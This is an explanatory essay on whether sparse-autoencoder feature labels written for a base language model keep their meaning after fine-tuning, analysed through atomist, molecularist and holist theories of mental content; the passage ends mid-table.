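# Whether a neural network feature keeps its meaning when fine-tuning changes the surrounding network

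## Features, fine-tuning and theories of content

In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input or of the network's own processing that the network represents. Researchers look for features in a language model, give them short English labels, and use the labels to describe what the model is doing on a given text. People seldom talk to the base model, which is the model that general pretraining produces. Developers first train it further, or fine-tune it, most often to make a chat model. Experiments can partly settle whether a label written for the base model still applies after fine-tuning. The answer also depends on what gives an internal state its meaning, which philosophers of mind and language have long disagreed about.

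Google's gemma-2-2b is a small base model. For each of its layers, Google has released a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, each meant to capture one feature. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) draws a random sample of these entries, including entry 5181 at layer 12, which is labelled "references to health-related issues and diseases". Google also fine-tuned gemma-2-2b to make a chat model. To detect when the chat model is handling a medical conversation, a researcher can feed its internal state at layer 12 into the base model's dictionary and check the value of entry 5181. But a high value may no longer mean "health", because the label describes how the entry behaved in the base model, and fine-tuning changed the weights both before and after layer 12.

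### From activations to latents

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers inside the model at any point are called its activations. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

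Single neurons make poor features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

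A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. As He, Wang and colleagues explain in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it takes an activation $x$ of *n* numbers and computes from it a much longer list of *m* numbers, $f_1$ to $f_m$, most of them zero. From those it then tries to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

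$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + c$$

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each of the *m* entries is a latent. The encoder multiplies the activation, number by number, with a vector $e_i$ that belongs to latent *i*, and adds up the results. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, which the latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to $f_i$, when it is active. The biases $b_i$ and $c$ are constants that the SAE learns along with the vectors. The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In the version that He and colleagues use, JumpReLU, it passes a number through unchanged if the number exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training lowers the loss

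$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda k$$

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, *k* is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each of them. Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, penalised the sum of the latents' activations instead of their number.

Which latents count as active in a state depends partly on the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Suppose an activation is (3.1, 3.8) and a dictionary has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three directions in a plane cannot all be orthogonal, so this is a small example of superposition. The encoder uses the same three vectors, with no biases and a threshold of 4 for every latent. It computes 3.1 for the first latent, 3.8 for the second, and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 4.9 for the third, so only the third is active. The reconstruction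 is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.04. If the penalty is $\lambda$ = 0.1 per active latent, the loss is 0.14. An encoder that activated the first two latents instead would reconstruct the activation perfectly but have a loss of 0.2, so training favours the single latent. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the single latent gives a loss of 0.05 and the pair gives 0.02, so training favours the pair.

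Real dictionaries are far larger. For one small model from Alibaba, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for 80 or 160 to be active at a time. They note that training is expensive, which is a practical reason to want an existing dictionary to keep working after the model changes.

A latent can also miss the feature it is meant to capture. In Grindrod's example, a dictionary has a latent for the name "Lily", and the pressure to keep few latents active can lead a second latent to represent "women's names that aren't Lily" instead of "women's names". Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

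### How a latent gets its label

The training loss has no term for meaning, so a latent is at first only a position in a list. Researchers label it later, based on the texts on which it is most active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, automated this labelling with a method from OpenAI. They collected passages on which a latent was active and had GPT-4 write a description. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

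Among the first five latents from an early layer of a small model, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label. A label that predicts a latent's activity badly in the base model will probably do so in the chat model too, so its failure there is not evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

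The texts that activate a latent are evidence about what causes its activity. Researchers can also study its effects by changing its activity and watching the output. Cunningham and colleagues did both for a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the prediction of "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". "Apostrophes" is still an incomplete description of this latent, because two others in the same dictionary were active on apostrophes in other settings, such as "I'll" and "don't". Bricken and colleagues treat causes and effects as separate tests of a good decomposition: researchers should be able to interpret both when a feature is active and what its activity does downstream, and the two interpretations should agree. They agree for the apostrophe latent, but may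 not after further training.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised body of text. It can change the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input, in every layer. It normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so the chat model has the same number of layers as its base and a residual stream of the same width. The base model's SAE can therefore be run on the chat model's activations without modification.

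The coordinates also carry over, at least at first, which is an advantage fine-tuned models have over separately trained ones. To move SAEs between separately trained models of different sizes, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, first had to learn a mapping from one residual stream to the other, because the thousandth number in one has no particular connection with the thousandth number in the other. A chat model starts as an exact copy of its base, so at the first step of fine-tuning no mapping is needed and every label is as good as it was. Much of what the base model learned survives to the last step, since the chat model can still spell and name capital cities, but how far any one latent has moved by then has to be measured.

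Fine-tuning doesn't change the SAE, because the SAE's weights are not part of the model. Latent 5181 therefore remains the same function of a layer-12 activation. But fine-tuning can change which activation the earlier layers produce from the same text, and what the later layers do with that activation.

### Content, vehicle and three views of meaning

Philosophers distinguish the content of a state, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "X" in quotation marks for an item in the head, perhaps the firing of certain neurons, and X without them for the thing that item is about. The vehicle alone does not determine the content. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use the same column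 as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. For latent 5181, the vehicle is a certain amount of activity along a certain direction, and the content, if the label is right, is health and disease. If the direction stays the same, so does the vehicle, but theories of content disagree about whether the content does too.

Those theories are primarily about words and human thoughts, so applying them to latents extends them. The extension is fairly small for causal theorists, who already expected the things that have content to be something like patterns of neural firing.

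Atomism is the view that each state has its content independently of the others. Its best-known defenders tie content to causes. Fred Dretske started from the idea that a state carries information about a condition, or indicates it, if, given suitable background conditions, the state never occurs without it. A state can't be mistaken about what it indicates in this sense, so Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating, a function it can acquire through learning. Jerry Fodor tried to explain why the thought *dog* means dog and not dog-or-fox, even though a fox in bad light can cause it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's answer was that foxes cause the thought only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. Neither Dretske's answer nor Fodor's is generally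 accepted. To find the content of latent 5181, an atomist would look at what in the text activates it and ignore the rest of the dictionary.

Ruth Millikan ties content to function differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. On her account, a representation stands between a producer and one or more consumers, and its content is the condition that had to hold for the consumers to do their job in the way that led to their survival. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near, so the slap means danger, even on the many occasions when there is none. By the same reasoning, the frog's visual signal means food, although any small dark moving thing will set it off. Content therefore depends on history and on how particular consumers use the signal, not on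 everything else in the frog. The consumers of a latent would be the later layers that read its direction. Training would be the nearest thing to selection, since it keeps the weights that lower the loss, and fine-tuning is a second round of it.

Molecularism is the view that a state's content depends on a limited set of other states. "Kill", for example, might depend on "cause" and "die" and little else. Michael Devitt and Michael Dummett have defended versions of this view. It is attractive because it allows some connections to matter without letting all of them matter, but it is hard to say which ones should. The traditional answer is the connections that hold by virtue of meaning alone, such as the one between "vixen" and "female fox", but W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can draw that line in a principled way. Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) lists other candidates,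 including the inferences that thinkers find compelling without further reasons and the regularities of use that explain all the others. For a network, the molecularist would need a comparable rule for deciding which neighbouring latents help determine a feature's content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines holism as the view that the determinants of meaning are so connected that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. Most holists reach this view by holding that a state's meaning depends on its whole role, which includes what causes it, what it combines with and what it causes. They argue that a thermostat can respond to heat, and a simple device to red things, without having the concepts *heat* or *red*, because having the concept *red* involves knowing that red things are coloured and are not blue. Once some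 such connections belong to the meaning, it is hard to exclude others, since "squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Atomists deny that any of these connections belongs to the meaning, while molecularists accept some and deny that the rest must follow.

Ned Block, Gilbert Harman and Paul Churchland have defended holistic theories of this kind, with differences that matter for a network. In Block's theory, roles stop at the surface of the body, and a second, external factor determines reference to things in the world. In Harman's, roles extend into the world and no second factor is needed. Churchland treats what a person means as a functional property of that person, individuated holistically. Block also notes that a role theory need not be holistic, since a theorist may count only part of the role as meaning. Critics object that under full holism,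 no meaning survives any change, and defenders commonly reply that similar meanings are enough.

### Which features are active and what their activity means

An SAE identifies which features are active in a model's internal state, relative to the choices its makers built in, but it does not determine what it means for a given feature to be active. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Grindrod used the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published to look up the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". Only four latents contributed noticeably. Their human labels mention forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself" (with a question mark), and verbs of the human body. The automated label for the body latent instead describes physical actions involving force or effort. When Grindrod read the passages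 that activated this latent most ("his knees flexed", "her nostrils flared"), it looked more like a latent for verbs that take a body part. These descriptions differ on what the latent means, but the same four latents contribute whichever one is right.

A good reconstruction also does not show that the parts have the meanings their labels give them. Grindrod compares it to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be duplicates, and one could rebuild words by recombining them, but a shared column would reflect fonts and spacing, not what the words mean. The case for meaning is stronger for SAE latents than for the strips of paper because so many latents have intelligible causes and effects, but that evidence is separate from a low reconstruction error.

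Holism is a thesis about only the second question. A person who thinks about lunch at noon and taxes at five has different thoughts at the two times, but this doesn't mean that the word "lunch" has changed its meaning. Similarly, a chat model and its base model may activate different latents on the same text even though every latent has kept its content.

The same activation is often compatible with either interpretation. Suppose latent 5181 is inactive in the base model when a user writes "How are you today?" but active in the chat model. Perhaps it still means health, and the chat model now represents an ordinary greeting as a question about health. Or perhaps it now means something wider, such as health or polite concern. This is Fodor's problem of the dog and the fox again, and the activation alone cannot settle it. To choose, a researcher needs to know what else activates the latent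 in the chat model and how later layers respond to it, and needs a view about which of those facts determine its content.

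## What holism predicts when part of a network changes

A full holist would say that latent 5181 no longer means health in the chat model, because fine-tuning changed something in the network. But this follows from holism only with a further assumption, which holism's defenders and critics have both tended to take for granted.

### From part of the role to all of it

Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the usual argument for holism as two premises and a conclusion about words and the inferences people draw with them. Restated for internal states, with the consequence for change added, it runs as follows:

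1. Part of a state's role helps to fix its content.
2. No principled line separates that part of the role from the rest.
3. So the state's whole role fixes its content.
4. A change anywhere in the system changes some part of every state's role.
5. So a change anywhere in the system changes the content of every state.

The idea that role matters to meaning owes much to Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can deny that they are the same thing without contradicting herself, so their meaning must involve more than their connection to Venus. People reason with the two names differently. For example, anyone who understands "the Morning Star" is ready to infer that it rises in the morning. A parallel case in a network would be two latents that are active on the same texts but affect the output differently.

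The claim that there is no principled line between analytic sentences, which are true by virtue of language alone, and sentences whose truth also depends on fact comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Truth in general depends on both language and fact. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, but also if "killed" had meant "begat". Quine denied that the truth of each sentence could be divided into a linguistic part and a factual part, because experience tests "the whole of science" rather than single sentences. When an observation conflicts with a theory, scientists can give up any of several statements, and in an extreme case they can plead hallucination or revise a law of logic. They can keep any sentence if they adjust enough others, and no sentence is immune to revision.

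Quine later called that last claim "needlessly strong", though Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that Quine's view never really changed. The case against analyticity may not depend on the claim. Topey (2018), in *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, argues that a quite minimal holism is enough if there is no principled criterion for when a meaning has changed, and that such a criterion is hard to find. Researchers who reuse a base model's labels would also benefit from such a criterion. A feature for dogs may raise the activity of hundreds of later features, and the weights don't show which of these effects are part of the feature's meaning and which only reflect facts about dogs.

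Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the whole role fixes content. Fodor and Lepore call this step a slippery slope, and Block (1998), in *Holism*, calls it a fallacy, although he has defended holism. We don't conclude that everyone is bald just because no principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Block still thinks the argument has some merit, because molecularists have yet to solve the problem of choosing which connections fix content.

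Fodor and Lepore also object that roles don't combine as meanings do, unless only analytic inferences count towards meaning. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way grammar combines them. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but this inference comes from neither word. If there are analytic inferences, a principled line exists after all and the second premise is false. If there are none, role can't be any part of meaning and the first premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Block's answer to a similar example about pet fish. Applied to brown cows, his answer is that a holist can count "dangerous if it's a cow" as part of the role of "brown". The roles then combine, and anyone who refuses to count it has already assumed that holism is false.

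Some holists avoid the slippery-slope argument by starting from an account of what content is. If a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a whole mind, a complete description of that role has to include every difference that could matter mentally. Block's example is two people in pain, one of whom says "darn" and the other "damn". Their pains have different effects and so differ in role. Their desires to avoid pain then differ in role too, as do the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on until the two people share no mental states.

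### Total change as an objection

In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) use the philosopher Peter Pagin's term "total change thesis" for the claim that any change in a language changes it completely. They note that this can be true only if there is a path of dependence from every word to every other.

Such paths are easy to find in a human mind. Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, trace one in a boy called Larry, who learns something new about feathers. This changes his concept of a feather, and also his concept of a bird, because he thinks of birds as feathered flying animals. He believes that birds are animals, so *animal* changes, then *human*, then *mommy*. If he also believes that his mother's hair is similar to his own, even *similar* changes.

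Margolis and Laurence constructed this chain in reply to Eric Lormand, who had tried to make holism stable by giving each concept many meanings, one for each rough test a person uses in applying it. Larry might test for birds by looking for feathered flying animals, or by asking what his mother calls a bird. On Lormand's account, changing one test would leave the others in place, and people who shared even one test could still agree and disagree. Margolis and Laurence point out that the tests are made of concepts. Under full holism, the tests all change together, so Larry loses all his meanings at once.

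Fodor and Lepore treat total change as a reason to reject the theories that lead to it, because it would rule out so much ordinary thought and talk. Suppose Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice and Mary doesn't. A holist who accepts total change has to say that they mean different things by "elephant", so they are not really disagreeing. They don't even agree that elephants are big animals, though both would say so. If Mary later adopts Peter's view, she hasn't changed her mind, since there is no single claim that she first rejected and then accepted. When she draws a new conclusion, her words change their meaning, so the conclusion no longer follows from the premises she started with. She could also fully understand only people whose beliefs she already shared, so she could learn nothing new from them.

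Psychology would also lose its generalisations. If no two people ever have the belief that they are in immediate danger, then "The belief that one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenaline" can apply to at most one person. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) lists this as one of Fodor's two reasons for rejecting holism, along with his view that it opened the way to relativism.

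The loss of generalisations is the most serious problem for interpretability, because a feature label is a small generalisation. "When latent 5181 is active, the text is about health" is useful only if it holds across many texts, and reusing the label assumes that it also holds across two models. Block replies on behalf of holists that psychology can do without laws about particular contents. It can use a general law instead: anyone who wants a goal and believes an action is required for it will try to perform that action. This law can be true even if no two people ever have the same goal. The sentence about danger and adrenaline is more like "large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which is true but not a law of physics.

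Block also compares a holistic mental state to the total configuration of a computer, including the contents of every register and disk cell. A given configuration hardly ever recurs, although exact laws determine which one comes next. This describes a language model quite literally. But someone who wants to know whether a chat model is handling a medical conversation needs a generalisation about health in particular, which a law covering all features alike won't provide.

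### The one-to-one assumption

Fodor and Lepore concede that a convinced role theorist might accept these consequences. Henry Jackman argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning holism (revised October 2026) that many holists don't have to. He distinguishes a term's meaning from its determinants, the facts that give it that meaning. Arguments against atomism and molecularism establish, at best, that the determinants are interconnected, so that changing one term's determinants changes those of all the others. The claim that the meanings also change needs a separate argument.

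Write $r$ for a state's role and $M(r)$ for the content that the role gives it. Suppose a change in the network turns every role $r$ into a slightly different role $r'$. Every content changes only if

$$r \neq r' \;\Rightarrow\; M(r) \neq M(r')$$

for all roles, which is to say that $M$ is one-to-one. If $M$ is many-to-one, different roles can have the same content, and a state may keep its content although its role has changed.

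Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, calls a holist radical if the map from beliefs to meanings is one-to-one and moderate if it is many-to-one. Jackman explains the difference with grades. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one more mark on one quiz may not change the grade, and two students with the same grade may have had different marks.

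According to one moderate theory, which draws on Donald Davidson's work, a speaker's words refer to whatever objects would make most of her beliefs true, with more weight for the beliefs that matter most to her. All her beliefs help determine what she means by "mug", but if she changes her mind about whether her favourite mug is in the kitchen or the study, the objects that best fit her beliefs are still mugs. Critics object that this theory gets reference wrong when people make systematic mistakes. If someone regularly calls salamanders "lizards", it seems to imply that his word "lizard" refers to both lizards and salamanders. Jackman replies that this person also believes both that all lizards are reptiles and that he means by "lizard" what zoologists mean, and that these beliefs are more central than any particular misidentification.

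Not every holist can take this way out. If content is the whole role, then $M(r) = r$, which is one-to-one. Jackman accepts that theorists who locate meaning entirely inside the head will often be in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* add that holists can't simply reject the connection between meaning and use, because most arguments for holism start from it.

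Holists can, however, loosen the tie between meaning and role while still defining meaning by role. Block describes David Lewis's proposal that a state only has to fit most of a role. If three inferences A, B and C are closely linked to the meaning of "if", we can define "if" as whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. A person who rejects any one of the three still means *if*. This definition refers only to role, but it makes $M$ many-to-one. A looser definition is also more likely to fit several different things at once.

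So knowing that everything in a neural network is connected to everything else isn't enough to tell whether a label still applies after fine-tuning. A holist also has to say what $M$ is, which requires a positive theory of how roles give rise to contents. Objections to atomism and molecularism don't provide one.

### Living with a one-to-one map

Holists who keep the one-to-one map have looked for other ways to make total change acceptable. Gilbert Harman and Block propose asking how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same. Belief already works by degrees in a similar way. A person can be fairly sure of each statement in a long list and still doubt that they are all true, which looks like a contradiction only if every statement must be either believed or disbelieved. On this proposal, Mary's new meaning for "elephant" would be so close to her old one that the difference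 would rarely matter.

Two people's meanings aren't always similar, even in ordinary cases. A lifelong resident's beliefs about Omaha may have little in common with those of someone who has never been there. Fodor and Lepore raise a more basic objection. Two people seem to mean something similar by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, but they share those beliefs only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which the holist denies. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are supposed to be similar.

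Grindrod and colleagues think that models of word use can supply a measure. In the simplest kind, a word's meaning is a list of how often it occurs near every other word. In their made-up example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws" and 77 times near "bark", while the figures for "cat" are 48 and 4. They built a real model like this from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. All the similarity scores they list for "know" changed (its similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass", which is rare in Stein, changed a great deal. Its nearest neighbours went from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

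The meaning of "know" changed if it consists of the exact scores, but not if it consists of the order of the word's neighbours, as Grindrod and colleagues prefer. Different sets of scores can give the same order, so their defence of similarity is partly a case of Jackman's moderate holism. Whether such comparisons answer Fodor and Lepore is still disputed.

Another reply relies on the two factors in Block's theory. Internal, or narrow, content is holistic, but people with different beliefs can share external, or wide, content. Mary and Peter can then disagree about elephants because they are talking about the same animals. Fodor and Lepore ask what keeps the two factors together, and why a word couldn't have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. Margolis and Laurence add that a theory of this kind is stable only to the extent that it isn't holistic. A latent's wide content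 would presumably be the property of the text that it tracks, and its narrow content would be its place in the computation. Most labels describe the wide content, so on this view a label could survive fine-tuning even if the narrow content never did.

Akeel Bilgrami appeals to context instead. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet and dissolves, but most of what each of you believes about sugar is irrelevant, so you can both mean exactly the same thing. When people disagree, however, the belief they don't share is the relevant one. Bilgrami can leave that belief out of the content, but the content is then less useful for explaining what they do, since their behaviour is likely to depend on the point in dispute.

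Robert Brandom ties meaning to the inferences people should draw, which vary less than the ones they actually draw. People have changed their minds about the atomic number of gold, but the correct inference about it has stayed the same. Some correct inferences do change, however. If gold became more expensive than platinum, we should no longer infer that a piece of gold is worth less per ounce than platinum, though "gold" would surely mean what it did before. This reply is also hard to apply to a network, because the nearest thing to a standard of correct use is the loss that training lowers, and fine-tuning usually changes which outputs get a low loss.

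### A network with four features

A small example shows where the theories differ. Suppose a network has four features, "dog", "barks", "cat" and "purrs". Text about dogs activates "dog", and text about cats activates "cat". The link from "dog" to "barks" has weight 0.8, the link from "dog" to "cat" has weight 0.5 (because texts about dogs often go on to mention cats), and the link from "cat" to "purrs" has weight 0.8. Fine-tuning lowers the weight of the link from "cat" to "purrs" to 0.6 and changes nothing else.

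When a text about dogs sets "dog" to 1, "barks" goes to 0.8 and "cat" to 0.5. "Purrs" goes to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before fine-tuning and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after it. No link into or out of "dog" has changed, but its indirect effect on "purrs" is a quarter weaker.

To keep the arithmetic simple, a feature's role here is the list of its direct and indirect effects on the other features, and theirs on it. The role's similarity before and after a change can be roughly measured as 1 minus the ratio of the total change in the list to the list's original total. For "dog" this is 1 − 0.1/1.7, or 0.94.

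| Feature | Role before | Role after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | barks 0.8, cat 0.5, purrs 0.4 | barks 0.8, cat 0.5, purrs 0.3 | 0.94 |
| "barks" | dog 0.8 | dog 0.8 | 1.00 |
| "cat" | dog 0.5, purrs 0.8 | dog 0.5, purrs 0.6 | 0.85 |
| "purrs" | dog 0.4, cat 0.8 | dog 0.3, cat 0.6 | 0.75 |

A strict holist, who keeps the one-to-one map, concludes that "dog" now has a different content because its role is different. The content of "barks" has changed too, although none of its numbers has, because its role is to respond to the feature that means *dog*, and no feature has quite that meaning any more. The change spread through Larry's concepts in the same way. It can affect a feature whose own activity and effects stay the same, as long as some path connects that feature to the altered weight. If the link from "dog" to "cat" were missing, the network would split into two separate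 pairs, and even a strict holist could say that "dog" had kept its content.

A graded holist accepts that "dog" has changed in meaning but thinks the important question is how much. By this measure, "dog" has changed a little, "cat" more and "purrs" most.

A moderate holist in Jackman's sense might say that "dog" hasn't changed. Suppose content depends only on whether each connection is strong (0.5 or more) or weak. Fine-tuning lowers the weight from "cat" to "purrs" from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still strong, and the indirect effect of "dog" on "purrs" is weak before and after, so all four features keep their content. If fine-tuning had lowered the weight to 0.4, "cat" would have changed. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and a serious version of the theory would have to justify the one it used.

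For a molecularist, whether "dog" keeps its content depends on which connections count. If only the link to "barks" counts, it does. But if the content of "dog" depends partly on that of "cat", and the content of "cat" partly on that of "purrs", the change reaches "dog" even though each feature depends on only one or two others. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's notes, a limited set of inferences for each word can still connect the whole language.

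For an informational atomist, the content of "dog" and "cat" hasn't changed, because the same texts activate them to the same degree as before. "Purrs" is a harder case because it is downstream of the altered weight. Suppose it counts as active only above 0.35. Texts about dogs used to raise it to 0.4 but now raise it only to 0.3, so its activity used to indicate dogs or cats and now indicates only cats. Atomists can therefore allow that fine-tuning changes a feature's content, but only if the feature comes after an altered weight. A change in the layers above layer 12 couldn't alter the content of latent 5181.

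On a function-based theory such as Ruth Millikan's, the content of "dog" depends on how other features use it. "Barks" and "cat" read it through the same weights as before, so nothing suggests that its content has changed. If fine-tuning had instead connected "dog" to a new use, such as refusing requests for veterinary advice, its content might have changed even if exactly the same texts activated it. Millikan developed the theory for animals, and it does not specify how much further training it takes to replace an old function with a new one.

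| Theory | "dog" in the example | When "dog" would change in general |
|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | Different content | After any change to a weight that some path connects to it |
| Graded holism | Slightly different (0.94) | By degrees, and more the more its role changes |
| Moderate holism | Same content, with a cut-off of 0.5 | When its role changes enough to cross a boundary |
| Molecularism | Same content, if only "barks" counts | When the change reaches a connection that counts |
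| Informational atomism | Same content | When different texts activate it |
| Function-based theory | Same content | When later layers come to use it for a different job |

### What a similarity score can test

Suppose researchers compared every feature in a base model with its counterpart in the chat model and found an average similarity of 0.99. A strict holist could accept this result, or even an average of 0.9999, without revising the theory, because strict holists claim only that the contents are not identical. Even a perfect score for one feature wouldn't refute them, since "barks" scores 1.00 in the example and a strict holist still counts its content as changed. Fine-tuning nearly always alters some weight that a path connects to the feature, and under strict holism that is enough to change the feature's content, whatever the similarity score.

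The case against strict holism therefore has to rest on arguments like Fodor and Lepore's about what we could not explain if it were true. Measurements can contribute to those arguments. If a label written for the base model predicts a latent's activity just as well in the chat model, something that matters for prediction has stayed the same. Researchers wanted the label to capture this, even if a strict holist would not call it content.

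Graded holism is easier to test because it says that a feature's meaning changes more when its role changes more. The test measures separately how much a feature's role has changed and how well its old label still describes when it is active and what its activity causes. A graded holist should expect labels to become less accurate as roles change more. Labels that stayed accurate after large changes in role, or failed when roles had hardly changed, would count against the theory. In the toy network, the change is also smaller for features further from the altered weight, but real fine-tuning may not follow this pattern.

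Researchers have to fix the measure before they look at the results, or a graded holist could call any score similar enough. Grindrod and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for conversation. Someone asks whether you like peas, you say yes, and they serve marrowfat peas, which you don't like. The two of you had meant slightly different things by "peas" all along, but it made no difference until then. Grindrod and colleagues suggest determining empirically how much difference people can tolerate, by finding out where communication breaks down. The equivalent for a reused label is how much change it takes before the label starts to mislead the people who rely on it.

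## Whether meaning can be compared across two networks

A graded holist who says that latent 5181 means nearly the same in the chat model as in the base model needs a way to measure similarity of meaning. Paul Churchland proposed one for neural networks, and Fodor and Lepore argued with him about it through most of the 1990s. They were discussing brains and very small networks, but most of their arguments also apply to a language model and its fine-tuned copy.

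### Points in a space

Churchland treated the state of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. In his early work, as Townsend (2023) recounts in *Representation in Neural Networks*, each dimension also stood for a property. A colour, for example, was a point whose coordinates gave the strength of light in different wavelength ranges. Two states had the same content if they were at the same point, and similar content if their points were close.

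One of Churchland's examples was a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell helped build. Its training set had 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without a face, and it later identified 98% of new photographs of the same people. In its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, faces and non-faces occupied separate regions of the space, and the face region had separate areas for men and women. Churchland took the average point of each area as its prototype, and points halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to faces of ambiguous gender.

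Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate objections they had been making since 1992. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a measure of similarity has to specify the respect, and in a semantic space the dimensions specify it. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the nose's owner in a space of faces, distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. Anyone who uses such a space therefore has to justify its dimensions. We could place apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, but we could also place red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the red of apples. Fodor and Lepore think that choosing dimensions is the old problem of choosing which connections belong to a meaning, in a new notation.

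They also ask where the dimensions get their meaning. If "apple" means what it does partly because of its position on the redness dimension, then redness can't get its meaning from apples. Churchland answered that the dimensions get their meaning from causal connections with the world. But if such a connection is enough for redness, it could also be enough for "dog", and the result would be atomism, in which positions in the space aren't needed to explain content.

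Their last objection is about spaces with different dimensions. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how much this affects the similarity of our concepts of Nebraska. Even if our spaces have the same dimensions, we may weight them differently. For example, you may think that engineers have to be well read and philosophers don't, while I think the opposite.

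Fodor and Lepore doubt that a measure of similarity would be much use anyway. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that let "dead" cover both would count some false sentences as true. Relying on similarity causes the same problem in explanations of behaviour. People who want diamonds don't want imitations, however similar they are, and people would act differently in a landscape they thought had a tiger in it, even if it was otherwise very similar to one without.

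The objection has force in interpretability because researchers use a latent's label to predict behaviour, even though they don't need it to settle when sentences are true. Suppose a latent is active on instructions for making poison before fine-tuning and on news reports of poisonings afterwards. The two contents are similar in most respects, but someone who relies on the latent to catch dangerous requests needs to know how they differ.

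### Distances instead of coordinates

In 1998, Churchland gave up the idea that a state's coordinates fix its content. He now said that its content depends on where the state lies relative to the other states in the same network. Joining a network's prototypes with lines forms a solid, usually with many dimensions. Two networks represent a subject in the same way if their solids have the same shape, even if the solids differ in position or orientation.

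A rotation shows the difference between absolute and relational position. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Suppose one network represents "river", "bank" and "money" by three such vectors in a plane, and a second network uses the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

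| | First network | Second network | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
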